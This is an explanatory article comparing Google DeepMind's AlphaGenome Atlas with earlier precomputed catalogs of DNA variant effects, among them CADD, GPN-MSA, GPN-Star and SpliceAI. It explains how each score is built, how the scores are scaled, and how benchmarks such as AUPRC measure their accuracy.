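# AlphaGenome Atlas compared with AlphaMissense and earlier precomputed catalogs of DNA variant effects

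## What a precomputed catalog of variant effects contains

AlphaGenome Atlas is a database of predicted effects for about nine billion single-letter changes in human DNA, essentially every possible change of this kind. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, opened it to academic researchers on 8 September 2026. Geneticists already used older catalogs, including CADD, SpliceAI and DeepMind's AlphaMissense, to look up variants they found in patients and research volunteers. All of these catalogs are precomputed, meaning that someone runs a predictive model once over every variant of some kind and stores the results for others to search.

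Each row in such a table identifies a variant by its chromosome, its position, the letter at that position in the reference genome (the standard human sequence with which laboratories compare other people's), and the letter that replaces it. The row also gives one or more scores for the variant. In a commentary on the Atlas, Switzerland Omics (2026) gives the example chr9:128225994:G>A, which means that an A replaces a G at position 128,225,994 on chromosome 9.

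### Three changes at three billion positions

DNA has two strands made of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T and C with G, so one strand determines the other, and we need to count only one letter per pair. The human genome has about three billion pairs (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*). A single-nucleotide variant, or SNV, replaces one letter with one of the other three, so there are about nine billion possible SNVs. DeepMind filled the Atlas by comparing each reference letter with its three possible replacements, according to *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* (Kahn, 2026).

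A catalog can list all nine billion possible single-letter changes, but there are too many possible short insertions and deletions (indels) to list. An insertion of ten letters can take 4¹⁰ forms, about a million, at every point in the genome. DeepMind therefore scored only indels that population databases had already recorded, a little over 100 million of them. To score any other indel, a user needs the model itself. This is one reason Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor*, ask developers to publish their models as well as their scores.

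### What a variant does depends on where it falls

A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA. If the gene codes for a protein, the cell reads the RNA three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. For example, the triplet GAG in the gene for beta-globin, part of the hemoglobin that carries oxygen in the blood, specifies glutamate. Nine SNVs are possible in this triplet. If T replaces the middle letter, GTG specifies valine instead, and this change causes sickle cell anemia. Geneticists call an SNV that exchanges one amino acid for another a *missense* variant. If A replaces the last letter, GAA still specifies glutamate, so the variant is *synonymous*. If T replaces the first letter, TAG is a stop signal, and the cell stops building the protein there, so the variant is *stop-gained*. The other six SNVs are all missense.

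Coding DNA makes up roughly 2% of the genome and contains about 180 million of the nine billion possible SNVs. The rest are non-coding and can act in several ways.

Most genes consist of exons, which stay in the finished RNA, separated by introns, which the cell cuts out during splicing. Almost every intron begins with GT and ends with AG, and a *splice-site* variant that disrupts either sequence can make the cell skip an exon or leave in part of an intron. *Deep intronic* variants lie farther from the exons. Most have no effect, but occasionally one creates a false splice site and the cell cuts the RNA in the wrong place. The *untranslated regions*, at the two ends of the finished RNA, are not translated into protein but influence how long the RNA lasts and how much protein the cell makes from it.

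Other non-coding DNA controls whether the cell copies a gene at all. A *promoter* is near the start of a gene, and copying cannot begin without it. An *enhancer* may be much farther away and increases the gene's activity, often only in certain cell types. Variants can disrupt promoters and enhancers or create new ones. In some leukemias, for example, mutations near the cancer gene TAL1 create an enhancer that increases the gene's activity. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, the January 2026 paper on the model behind the Atlas, covers this case at length. *Intergenic* variants fall between genes. Some of them are in enhancers, but most have no known consequence.

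The categories overlap because a synonymous variant can disrupt splicing, and a missense variant can both disrupt splicing and change the protein. Spielmann and Kircher (2022) point out in *Computational and experimental methods for classifying variants of unknown clinical significance* that models specialized in one mechanism miss such double effects.

### Millions of variants in one patient

Sequencing one person reveals three to four million short variants according to Spielmann and Kircher, or four to five million according to another review, *The Impact of Modern Technologies on Molecular Diagnostic Success Rates*. Nearly all of them are ordinary human variation, but a severe inherited disease often results from just one variant, or from two that damage both copies of the same gene.

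Laboratories shorten the list by discarding variants that are common in the population or shared by healthy relatives. The remaining list is still long, and a ranking score alone will not narrow it to one variant. If a patient's variants were a random draw from the nine billion, 30,000 to 40,000 of them would fall in the top 1% of the catalog. The true number is probably lower, because natural selection has removed many of the worst changes from the population.

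Brandes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, estimates that only about half of patients with rare genetic disorders receive a clear molecular diagnosis. As of 2022, sequencing the whole genome instead of just the exons had not helped much. Spielmann and Kircher attribute this partly to laboratories, which often sequence the whole genome but analyze only the exons because there are too many non-coding variants and their possible effects are too varied.

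When a variant looks suspicious but the evidence is inconclusive, the laboratory reports it as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), the middle of five classes that run from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing). Cooper (2015), in *Parlez-vous VUS?*, complains that the label conveys very little because it is compatible with any disease risk from zero to one. A catalog of predictions is attractive mostly because it offers some evidence about these variants.

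### Why compute the predictions in advance

Measuring variant effects would be better than predicting them, but experiments that test every possible SNV in a gene or regulatory element at once have so far covered only a small part of the genome, so prediction is still needed for the rest. The Atlas of Variant Effects Alliance, which is separate from AlphaGenome Atlas, promotes these experiments, and *An Atlas of Variant Effects to understand the genome at nucleotide resolution*, a paper by its members, proposes extending them to the whole genome.

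According to the technical blog post *AlphaGenome Evolution*, predicting the effect of one variant takes less than a second on a modern graphics processor. At a full second each, nine billion variants would take one processor 285 years, or 10,000 processors about ten days. Even the four million variants of a single patient would take one processor 46 days. It makes little sense for every hospital to repeat a computation that a company with a large data center can do once.

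Researchers can use the Atlas in a browser. Before it came out, about 9,000 researchers had used AlphaGenome through its programming interface, which required writing code, according to Agentpedia's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026). The Atlas also offers downloadable files for bulk work. The file with its main ranking score for every SNV is 88.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Storing the scores also makes them uniform, since two laboratories that look up the same variant get the same number from the same version of the model. Ranking variants requires the complete list, because nobody can know that a variant is in the top 1% without scoring the rest. Livesey and colleagues also argue for downloadable files, because many predictors existed only as websites and they found that a good number of those disappeared within a few years.

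Each row in a precomputed catalog describes the effect of a single change to the reference genome. But a patient carries millions of variants together, and a second variant nearby may alter the effect of the first. The catalog also doesn't reflect improvements to the model until someone recomputes it.

Precomputed catalogs of variant effects existed before the Atlas. Switzerland Omics cites dbNSFP, a long-running collection of scores mainly for protein-altering variants. *Genome-wide prediction of disease variant effects with a deep protein language model* had also already made its scores for every possible missense variant available on a public website.

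### Three things a score can estimate

Developers describe their scores as measures of "variant effect", "functional effect", "deleteriousness" or "pathogenicity", among other terms. Livesey and colleagues give this loose naming as one reason the tools are hard to compare. The scores represent three different quantities.

Some scores estimate a **molecular effect**, meaning how much a variant changes something measurable in a cell, such as the amount of RNA a gene produces or where the cell splices it. Others estimate **harm to evolutionary fitness**, meaning how much the variant reduces survival and reproduction. Developers infer this indirectly, from conservation (how little a position has changed across species) or from the variant's rarity among living people. A third kind of score estimates the **probability of causing disease**, which is what a patient wants to know.

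The sickle cell variant shows how much a variant's effects on molecules, fitness and disease can differ. It changes the protein drastically, because the altered hemoglobin clumps into fibers when oxygen runs low. It has little effect on splicing or the amount of RNA, so a model of gene regulation could correctly score it near zero. People with one copy resist severe malaria, so selection has kept the variant at several percent or more of chromosomes in parts of Africa. A score that uses rarity as its measure of harm would therefore place it among the harmless variants. Yet two copies almost always cause a grave disease, while one copy usually causes none. A catalog with one row per variant does not record this difference.

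A variant can also have a large molecular effect without causing disease. Most Europeans who can digest milk as adults can do so because an SNV in an enhancer keeps their lactase gene switched on after childhood.

These estimates are still related. A variant that severely damages an essential protein tends to score as harmful on all three, which is why fitness scores work as well as they do in the search for disease variants. But Spielmann and Kircher treat evidence that a variant alters a molecule as only the first of several steps toward calling it pathogenic. Conservation can also mislead. *DNA Sequence Analysis in Clinical Medicine, Proceeding Cautiously* notes that a letter that causes disease in humans is sometimes the normal letter in another species. Conservation is also imprecise at single positions. In Cooper's example, six changes are expected by chance at a site across the species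 compared, but only three have occurred, which could be due to selection or luck. Twelve changes where 24 are expected would be much stronger evidence of selection, but reaching those counts requires more genomes from more species.

A variant in the top 1% of the Atlas's ranking scores higher than 99% of SNVs. Switzerland Omics warns that this does not mean a 99% probability of disease.

### ClinVar, gnomAD and the measure of success

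Papers on these catalogs often use two public databases for training and testing. One is gnomAD, the Genome Aggregation Database, which records how common variants are in large populations. Clinicians use it mainly to rule out causes of disease. If a dominant disease strikes one person in 100,000, a variant that one person in 100 carries is very unlikely to be its cause. Version 3.1 listed 759 million short variants from some 76,000 genomes. Even if all of them were SNVs, they would fill only about 8% of a nine-billion-row table, so most rows describe a change that this release had never recorded. Those rows are still useful because, as Cooper notes, the world's population is so large that every new mutation compatible with life has many carriers somewhere.

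ClinVar, which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information has run since 2013, collects the judgments of clinical laboratories and expert panels on whether variants cause disease. In January 2022 it held more than 1.1 million variants, and the largest class, with more than 400,000, was "uncertain significance". Most are coding variants, because that is where laboratories have looked. Developers test a score by checking whether it ranks ClinVar's pathogenic variants above its benign ones. This test is not fully independent, because laboratories use population frequency, and sometimes older prediction scores, to reach their judgments. A model trained on frequencies has therefore, in effect, been trained on many of the benign labels, as Livesey and colleagues warn.

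The usual yardstick in these tests is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged variants that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful variants that the user has flagged. Suppose a test set has 1,000 variants, four of them harmful, and a score places those four at ranks 1, 4, 10 and 40. Someone reading down the list sees this:

| Rank of harmful variant | Harmful found so far | Precision | Recall |
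|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.30 | 75% |
| 40 | 4 of 4 | 0.10 | 100% |

Averaging the four precisions, the standard way to compute the area, gives 0.475. A perfect ordering would score 1, and a random ordering would score about 0.004, the share of harmful variants in the set.

An older measure, AUROC, is how often a randomly chosen harmful variant ranks above a randomly chosen benign one. It is 98.9% here, yet a reader who wants to find all four harmful variants must also check 36 benign ones. AUPRC reflects the share of benign variants a reader must check, so it is the better guide when harmful variants are rare.

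AUPRC also depends on the test set. With ten times as many benign variants of the same kind, the harmful ones fall to ranks 1, 22, 73 and 364. The older measure stays at 98.9%, but AUPRC drops to 0.29, even though the model and its scores are unchanged. Two AUPRC figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same set of variants, or at least from sets with the same share of harmful ones.

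## CADD and GPN: earlier scores for every position in the genome

Geneticists have been able to look up a score for any possible human SNV since 2014, twelve years before the Atlas opened. Martin Kircher, Daniela Witten and colleagues introduced CADD (Combined Annotation-Dependent Depletion) in *A general framework for estimating the relative pathogenicity of human genetic variants* (2014). They computed scores for all 8.6 billion SNVs possible in the reference genome of the time. GPN (genomic pretrained network), a newer family of models from Yun Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, also comes with a score for every SNV.

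CADD and GPN both estimate how much a variant harms evolutionary fitness. CADD combines many facts about each variant, whereas GPN works directly from the aligned genomes of many species.

### Learning from missing mutations

CADD's developers trained it to predict harm using two large sets of variants with proxy labels, which they inferred from evolution rather than from diagnoses or experiments. They did not train it on variants that clinicians had already classified, because there are few of these and they cluster in and around genes.

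One set contains changes that arose in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee's and have since spread to nearly everyone. *CADD* (Rentzsch, Witten and colleagues, 2018) describes these as variants that 95% to 100% of human chromosomes carry but that are absent from the reconstructed genome of the human-ape ancestor. The set includes about 15 million SNVs and 1.8 million indels. The developers call them proxy-neutral, because variants that lasted through millions of years of natural selection must mostly be harmless or nearly so.

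The other set is simulated. It contains an equal number of mutations scattered across the genome, with the same mix of letter changes and similar local mutation rates. Selection has never acted on these mutations, so some would be harmful if they occurred in a person. The developers call this set proxy-deleterious, although many of the mutations, probably most, are harmless.

A model can learn from such unreliable labels because harmful variants are scarcer in the human-derived set than in the simulated one. Suppose each set has a million variants. The simulated set might include 1,000 stop-gained variants and the human-derived set only 50, because selection removed the rest. A stop-gained variant is then 20 times as likely to come from the simulated set as from the human-derived one. For variants deep inside introns, the counts might be 300,000 and 301,000, so a variant's location there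 is almost no evidence of which set it came from.

More generally, if selection has removed a share *s* of one kind of variant, the odds that a variant of that kind is simulated rather than human-derived are proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). This quantity is 1 when selection has removed nothing and 20 when it has removed 95%. The simulated set also contains harmless variants, which weaken the contrast between the sets but do not reverse it, because similar variants appear in the human-derived set. The "depletion" in CADD's name refers to the shortage of harmful variants in the human-derived set.

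### From a list of annotations to a raw score

CADD describes each variant with annotations, more than 100 in version 1.7. They include the variant's consequence (such as missense or synonymous), its distance from the nearest exon boundary, the conservation of the position, and laboratory measurements of activity in the surrounding DNA. Some annotations are predictions from older tools, such as SIFT and PolyPhen-2 for missense variants.

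The 2014 version separated the two sets with a support vector machine, a method that looks for the best boundary between two groups. Later versions use logistic regression, which multiplies each annotation *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

raw score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights until the sum approximates the log odds that a variant is simulated. The raw score is positive when the variant looks more like the simulated set and negative when it looks more like the survivors. Because a plain sum cannot give conservation more weight for a missense variant than for an intergenic one, the developers also include products of annotations, such as conservation multiplied by a marker for missense.

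CADD's training labels are so noisy that how well it separates the two training sets would be a poor measure of its quality. Its developers instead test it on ClinVar variants and laboratory experiments, and they use some of the same kind of data to tune its settings. Clinical labels have therefore had some influence on CADD, although it does not learn its weights from them.

### What version 1.7 added

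To develop the current version, Schubach, Maass and colleagues (2024, *CADD v1.7*) added candidate annotations to the previous model one at a time and tested each on suitable data. One candidate came from ESM-1v, a protein language model from Meta trained on databases of protein sequences to predict which amino acid belongs at each position. CADD uses the logarithm of the ratio between ESM-1v's probabilities for the new amino acid and the original one.

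| Added annotation | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1v, for missense variants | Correlation with laboratory measurements of about 31,000 variants | 0.217 | 0.250 |
| ESM-1v, for indels that keep the triplets in step | AUROC, 1,655 pathogenic and 2,088 benign variants | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| APARENT2, which predicts where the cell ends an RNA | Average precision, 23 pathogenic and 3,865 benign variants | 0.105 | 0.381 |
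| Zoonomia, conservation across 241 mammals | Correlation with population frequency, 100,000 SNVs | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| Roulette, a model of local mutation rates | Correlation with population frequency, 100,000 SNVs | 0.045 | 0.058 |

The largest increase, from APARENT2, is based on only 23 pathogenic variants. The correlations with population frequency are still tiny, partly because chance strongly affects how common a harmless variant becomes.

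ESM-1v alone still did better than the new CADD on the laboratory measurements, but CADD did better on ClinVar's missense variants. Schubach and colleagues explain that the experiments measure only damage to the protein, whereas a missense variant in a patient may also disturb splicing or some other step, effects that CADD's other annotations can pick up.

For regulatory DNA, the team wanted to use Enformer, a large neural network that predicts gene activity from sequence, but it needed about four seconds per variant on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 30 million training variants would take nearly four years, and all nine billion SNVs would take more than 1,100 years. So they built RegSeq, a much smaller network that uses 500 letters of sequence to predict whether the DNA is open (accessible to the proteins that control genes). They trained it on data from seven human cell lines.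 RegSeq performed about as well as Enformer on experiments that had mutated promoters and enhancers letter by letter, and adding it to CADD improved CADD's results on nearly all of those elements.

Together, all the additions raised CADD's AUROC on ClinVar only from 0.981 to 0.982, since it already had little room to improve on that test. Schubach and colleagues acknowledge that CADD is weaker on harmful non-coding variants, which they attribute to a shortage of good annotations for non-coding regions.

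### The PHRED-scaled score

Raw scores have no fixed meaning. A value of 2.5 in one version of CADD may correspond to 1.9 in the next, because the annotations and weights have changed. The developers therefore sort all possible SNVs from the highest raw score to the lowest and convert each variant's place in the list to a PHRED-scaled score:

PHRED-scaled score = −10 × log₁₀(rank ÷ total)

The fraction rank ÷ total is the share of SNVs that score at least as high as the variant. Each time this share becomes ten times smaller, its base-10 logarithm falls by one. Multiplying the logarithm by −10 gives a positive score that rises by ten points instead. For example, a variant ranked 45 million out of nine billion is in the top 0.5%. The logarithm of 0.005 is about −2.3, so the variant's score is about 23.

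| PHRED-scaled score | Share of SNVs at or above it | Number, out of nine billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 billion |
| 10 | 10% | 900 million |
| 20 | 1% | 90 million |
| 30 | 0.1% | 9 million |
| 40 | 0.01% | 900,000 |
| 99.5 | the top variant alone | 1 |

A threshold of 20 still leaves about 90 million variants, and 30 leaves about nine million. The share of variants at or above a given score is 10^(−score/10), so a threshold of 25 leaves 0.32%, or about 28 million.

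Most of the scale covers the highest-ranked variants. Nine tenths of all SNVs score between 0 and 10, so two variants in that range can have quite different raw scores but almost the same scaled score. Rentzsch and colleagues recommend raw scores for comparing groups of variants, such as those from patients and healthy people, and scaled scores for picking out candidates. According to Switzerland Omics, the main Atlas table also provides raw values for its ranking score, AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI).

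### Why a rank is not a probability

The scale is named after Phred, a program for DNA sequencing. In sequencing, a score of 20 means a 1% chance that the machine has misread a letter. CADD applies the same logarithm to a variant's rank instead of a probability.

The formula gives exactly 1% of SNVs a score of 20 or more, regardless of how accurate the model is or how many variants cause disease. A score therefore can't be converted into a probability of disease without separate data on how many of the high-scoring variants cause it.

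If 30,000 of a patient's variants score at least 20 and exactly one of them causes the disease, a variant picked at random from that group has a one in 30,000 chance of being the cause. Evidence about the affected gene, the patient's relatives and the variant's frequency can greatly raise that chance.

CADD's developers have always advised against a universal cut-off. A cut-off of 20, for example, would separate variants scoring 19.9 and 20.1 but group the second with a variant scoring 45. Rentzsch and colleagues add that a sensible threshold depends on the severity of the disease, whether one damaged copy of the gene is enough to cause it, and how many candidates the laboratory can investigate. They suggest working down the ranked list instead.

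Some researchers use a cut-off anyway. *Identification of potential causal variants for premature ovarian failure*, a study of patients' protein-coding DNA, classified variants with CADD scores of 20 or more as pathogenic and the rest as benign. This rule would classify 90 million possible SNVs as pathogenic if applied to the whole catalog. It would also classify a disease-causing variant with a score of 19 as benign, removing it from the search.

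### How GPN learns from aligned genomes

Conservation is one of CADD's most useful annotations, especially outside genes, where there are few others. To measure it, researchers align the genomes of many species so that each column contains the letters that descend from one ancestral position. PhyloP, a standard conservation score, estimates whether a column has changed more slowly than it would have without selection. PhastCons also uses the neighboring columns to find conserved stretches. Both give one value per position, so all three possible SNVs at a position receive the same conservation score.

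*A DNA language model based on multispecies alignment* (Benegas, Albors and colleagues, 2025) introduced GPN-MSA, which can score the three possible letter changes at a position separately. MSA stands for multiple-sequence alignment. The model reads a window of 128 aligned positions from humans and 89 other vertebrates. During training, the developers hide 15% of the human letters, and the model predicts each hidden letter from the surrounding human sequence and the other species' letters.

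Suppose the hidden letter is an A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.970, G 0.028, and C and T 0.001 each, perhaps because several species have a G at this position. The score of a variant is the log-likelihood ratio:

score = log(probability of the new letter ÷ probability of the reference letter)

With natural logarithms, the change from A to G scores log(0.028 ÷ 0.970), or about −3.5. The change from A to C scores −6.9. A more negative score means the new letter fits less well, given what evolution has kept at similar positions. Benegas and colleagues prefer to treat the scores as a continuum but suggest −7 for anyone who needs a cut-off, the point at which the new letter is about 1,100 times less probable than the reference letter.

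The developers left the ten primates closest to humans out of the training data, because a model given the chimpanzee's letter could copy it and nearly always be right. They also trained mainly on the most conserved 5% of the genome. In poorly conserved regions, they sometimes replaced the correct answer with a random letter, which discourages confident predictions and pulls the scores there toward neutral. Training on conserved DNA may cause the model to miss functional sites that evolved recently.

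Training took three and a half hours on four graphics processors. The same processors could score about 25 million variants an hour, so nine billion would take 15 days. The finished table is free to download.

GPN-MSA has no list of genes, but it learned some of the information one would provide. The team examined positions on chromosome 22 where all 89 other species have the same letter. PhyloP cannot distinguish between the possible changes at such a position, but GPN-MSA gave stop-gained and missense variants worse scores than synonymous ones, evidently because the surrounding sequence indicates how the cell will read the triplet.

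### How GPN-MSA performed

Benegas and colleagues compared GPN-MSA with CADD, ESM-1b (an earlier relative of ESM-1v) and several conservation scores. In the table below, COSMIC is a database of mutations in tumors, and OMIM is a catalog of inherited diseases and their genes.

| Harmful variants | Comparison variants | Measure | GPN-MSA | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,273 pathogenic missense (ClinVar) | 15,402 common missense (gnomAD) | AUROC | 0.969 | 0.963 |
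| 21,275 pathogenic missense (ClinVar) | 26,993 benign missense (ClinVar) | AUROC | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| 183 missense frequent in tumors (COSMIC) | 15,399 common missense (gnomAD) | AUPRC | 0.355 | 0.214 |
| 406 regulatory (OMIM) | 2,573,918 common regulatory (gnomAD) | AUPRC | 0.127 | 0.048 |

The ranking on ClinVar depends on which harmless variants are used for comparison. GPN-MSA came first when these were common variants. It finished slightly behind CADD and ESM-1b when they were ClinVar's own benign variants, though the three were practically equal on that test. Two DNA language models that do not use alignments scored only 0.60 and 0.50 on the test with common variants, where 0.50 is chance level.

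The regulatory test is more informative, because the older scores had done poorly there. Harmful variants make up only 0.016% of that test set, so an AUPRC of 0.127 is about 800 times what chance would give. It is still far from good enough for diagnosis, since most of the top-ranked variants are false alarms. GPN-MSA correctly gave an extreme score to one variant that causes extra fingers or toes. That variant is in an enhancer that controls the developmental gene SHH from a million letters away.

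Another comparison needed no disease labels. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so the variants that a good score ranks as most harmful should include many rare ones and few common ones. For each score, the team set a threshold that only 30 common gnomAD variants passed, then counted the passing variants that gnomAD had recorded just once. The odds ratio in favor of rare variants was 104 for GPN-MSA and 35 for the best competitor. This is strong evidence that GPN-MSA can separate rare variants from common ones. Benegas and colleagues leave open how well it separates harmful rare variants from harmless rare ones, which is the harder task clinicians face.

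In this comparison, CADD did better than GPN-MSA on one group of variants, those close to exon boundaries. GPN-MSA gave nearly all of them extreme scores and did poorly at identifying the harmless ones.

### GPN-Star and the choice of species

Ye, Benegas and colleagues presented GPN-Star, a successor to GPN-MSA, in *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* on 9 September 2026, the day after the Atlas opened. The developers' documentation now lists GPN-MSA as deprecated.

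GPN-Star also takes the species' family tree as input. It groups close relatives and weighs each group's DNA letters by its evolutionary distance, so a dozen similar monkey species need not count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. This made it practical to train separate versions on vertebrates, mammals and primates.

The scores also allow for differences in mutation rate. A position can vary between species because changes there are harmless or because it mutates often. For example, a C followed by a G turns into a T unusually often. The data would contain many Ts at such positions, so a model that only predicts letters would underestimate the harm of a change to T. The developers therefore compare each prediction with the model's predictions for similar mutations at sites that appear free of selection.

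The best choice of species depends on the variant. Ye and colleagues found that the vertebrate version did best on ClinVar's missense variants, where it matched ESM-1b and beat CADD, while the mammal version did best on non-coding disease variants. Proteins change slowly, so even comparisons with fish are useful. But in regulatory DNA, as Monti and Ohler (2023) explain in *Toward Identification of Functional Sequences and Variants in Noncoding DNA*, an enhancer can keep working while its binding sites, the short sequences where regulatory proteins attach, disappear in one place and reappear nearby. The letters in an alignment column then no longer have the same function in every species, and an important position may look unconserved.

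*GPN-Star* (2026), an article on the website Anthropology.net, describes a variant that the primate version of GPN-Star identifies as harmful but PhyloP and PhastCons rate as nearly harmless. The variant, chr19:852326:A>T, causes cyclic neutropenia, a disease in which patients periodically run short of infection-fighting white blood cells. It alters the sequence that marks where the cell should begin translating an RNA.

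Ye and colleagues also tested the scores on ordinary traits such as those in the UK Biobank, a British study of half a million volunteers. Studies of such traits usually find a cluster of neighboring variants that people inherit together, and a statistical method called fine-mapping estimates the probability that each one is responsible. The mammal version was better than any competing model at separating probable causes (probability above 0.9) from unlikely ones (below 0.01), for both missense and non-coding variants.

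The team then added GPN-Star to DeepRVAT, a program that pools the rare variants in each gene and tests whether they affect a trait. With 34 traits and protein-coding sequences from 161,822 people, DeepRVAT found 402 significant genes on average, up from 383 without GPN-Star. Larger studies had also found 353 of the 402, compared with 338 of the 383. The gain is modest, but DeepRVAT already used AlphaMissense and other strong predictors, so GPN-Star must have added information they lacked.

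GPN-Star also has precomputed scores for all SNVs, and the GPN documentation shows how to annotate variants with them without running the model. Indels are harder to score because the model depends on a fixed alignment.

### What a fitness score leaves out

A high score from CADD or GPN could mean a damaged protein, a lost splice site or a broken enhancer. The scores don't show which process the variant affects, in which tissue, or whether it makes a gene more or less active. When Schubach and colleagues compared CADD with experiments on promoters and enhancers, they had to ignore whether each mutation raised or lowered activity.

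CADD with RegSeq gives high scores to a binding site in the promoter of F9, the gene for a blood-clotting protein called factor IX. In laboratory tests, mutations in that site sharply reduce the promoter's activity. But the scores alone do not indicate that the liver would make too little factor IX, which a doctor treating a bleeding disorder would need to know. In other diseases the problem is too much activity, and a treatment that helps in one case could do harm in the other.

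CADD users can recover some of this, because they can download the annotations along with the score and see, for example, that a variant is next to an exon boundary. Information about tissue is harder to recover. Schubach and colleagues have considered separate CADD models for different cell types but expect many of them would be nearly identical. Ye and colleagues tried keeping only high-scoring variants near genes or regulatory elements that are active in a given tissue. This helped for brain and blood traits but did not consistently beat using the score alone. AlphaGenome instead predicts thousands of molecular measurements, many of them for particular tissues and cell types.

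Supporters of fitness-based scores can reply that not having to identify the mechanism is also an advantage. Selection acts on the whole organism, so it reflects harm from any process in any tissue, including during brief stages of embryonic development that no laboratory has measured. A model of molecular effects can only predict the kinds of measurement in its training data.

The GPN-Star results give this reply considerable support. On non-coding disease variants from OMIM and a similar database, Enformer, AlphaGenome and Borzoi, another molecular model, did much worse than GPN-Star, and the gap was widest in distant enhancers. GPN-Star's advantage may be partly circular, since experts sometimes use conservation when they judge whether a variant causes disease. But GPN-Star also came first in the fine-mapping results, which are harder to dismiss because their labels come from statistical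 associations in living people.

But selection acts only on harm that affects reproduction. A variant that causes dementia at 75 may barely reduce the number of children its carriers have, and so leave little trace in the human lineage or in an alignment of a hundred species. Comparing species also reveals little about functions that are new in humans. Ye and colleagues expect that studying these functions will require genomes from human populations and from extinct relatives such as Neanderthals.

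## SpliceAI and PromoterAI: catalogs for one molecular process

Unlike CADD and GPN, SpliceAI and PromoterAI each cover a single molecular process, and their scores describe how a variant changes it. SpliceAI covers splicing. Kishore Jaganathan and colleagues at Illumina, a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, released it in 2019. PromoterAI, which Illumina released in 2025, covers promoters.

### How SpliceAI scores a variant

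An intron starts at its *donor* site, usually GT, and ends at its *acceptor* site, usually AG. These pairs of letters also occur by chance throughout the genome, so a model needs much more of the surrounding sequence to identify the real sites.

SpliceAI is a neural network with 32 layers. For each letter in a gene, it takes as input that letter and the 5,000 letters on either side, and outputs the probabilities that the letter marks a donor, an acceptor, or neither. According to *Machine Learning Approaches for the Prioritization of Genomic Variants Impacting Pre-mRNA Splicing*, a review of such tools, the developers used about 20,000 transcripts (the RNA copies of genes) with known splice sites. They kept chromosomes 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 for testing and trained on the others. SpliceAI therefore learned from ordinary human genes, without labels for harmful or harmless variants.

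To score a variant, SpliceAI makes its predictions twice, once for the reference sequence and once for the sequence with the variant. It then compares the two at every position near the variant:

donor loss = largest value of (donor probability in the reference − donor probability with the variant)

If a letter's donor probability falls from 0.97 to 0.05, the donor loss is 0.92. Donor gain measures a rise instead, and acceptor loss and gain work the same way. Each of these four delta scores is between 0 and 1 and comes with the position where the change is largest. By default, the comparison covers the variant and 50 letters on either side, or 101 positions in all, according to *OpenSpliceAI provides an efficient modular implementation of SpliceAI*.

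The largest of the four scores is the variant's overall score. Illumina suggests a cut-off of 0.2 for users who want to miss as few splicing variants as possible, 0.8 for those who want few false alarms, and 0.5 for general use.

### From delta scores to a change in the RNA

The SPINK1 gene encodes a protein that protects the pancreas from one of its own digestive enzymes, and damaging variants raise the risk of chronic pancreatitis. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining full-length gene assay and SpliceAI to interpret the splicing impact*, compared SpliceAI's stored scores for variants in this gene with measured effects on splicing. They put copies of the whole gene, each carrying one variant, into cultured cells and examined the RNA.

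One of their variants is c.87G>A, where c.87 means the 87th letter of the coding sequence. It changes the triplet GAG to GAA, so a table of amino acid changes would list it as synonymous. SpliceAI gives it a donor loss of 0.92 at letter 87 and an acceptor loss of 0.87 at letter 56, which are the two ends of exon 2 of SPINK1. When an exon loses the splice sites at both ends, the cell probably skips it. The RNA would then lack 32 letters, and because 32 is not a multiple of three, the cell would read every later triplet out of step. Wu and colleagues found that all the RNA from the variant gene lacked exon 2.

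If the delta scores show a loss at both ends of an intron, the intron probably stays in the RNA. A gain suggests that the cell will cut the RNA at a new site. In one of Illumina's examples, a variant in the muscle gene RYR1 has a donor gain of 0.91 two letters from the variant, while a donor 29 letters before the new one has a loss of only 0.08. If the cell used the new site instead of the earlier one, the exon would gain 29 letters, which would also change how the letters after them are grouped into triplets.

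Several SPINK1 variants near the end of exon 2 show that a delta score does not measure how much of the RNA changes. The percentages below are approximate because they come from the relative brightness of bands on a gel.

| SPINK1 variant | Acceptor loss | Donor loss | RNA lacking exon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c.87G>A | 0.87 | 0.92 | 100% |
| c.86A>G | 0.84 | 0.67 | 81% |
| c.86A>T | 0.81 | 0.58 | 16% |
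| c.86A>C | 0.51 | 0.23 | none |
| c.84A>G | 0.49 | 0.25 | 92% |

The last two variants have almost the same scores, yet one had no effect and the other disrupted nearly all the RNA. Across many genes, however, the score rises with the severity of the effect. *Evidence-based recommendations for application of construct-based splicing data in clinical variant classification* reports median scores of 0.025 for variants that left splicing intact, 0.125 for those that caused a low level of abnormal splicing, 0.38 for an intermediate level and 0.96 for a high or complete level. Scores near the extremes are therefore much easier to interpret than those in the middle.

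### What the precomputed files contain

Illumina's files cover every possible SNV within genes, along with insertions of one letter and deletions of one to four letters. Researchers can use them for free, but companies need a license. The files have no scores for variants between genes, and they depend on the genes and transcripts listed in version 24 of the GENCODE catalog.

The SpliceAI catalog includes deep intronic variants, for which a specialized score is especially useful. *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* tested several tools on 36 disease-causing and 103 benign intronic variants in genes for inherited blindness. SpliceAI's AUROC was 0.917, compared with 0.657 for CADD and 0.554 for GPN-Star, which is close to chance. AlphaGenome, which also predicts splicing, scored 0.902, but the test was too small to show whether SpliceAI is better.

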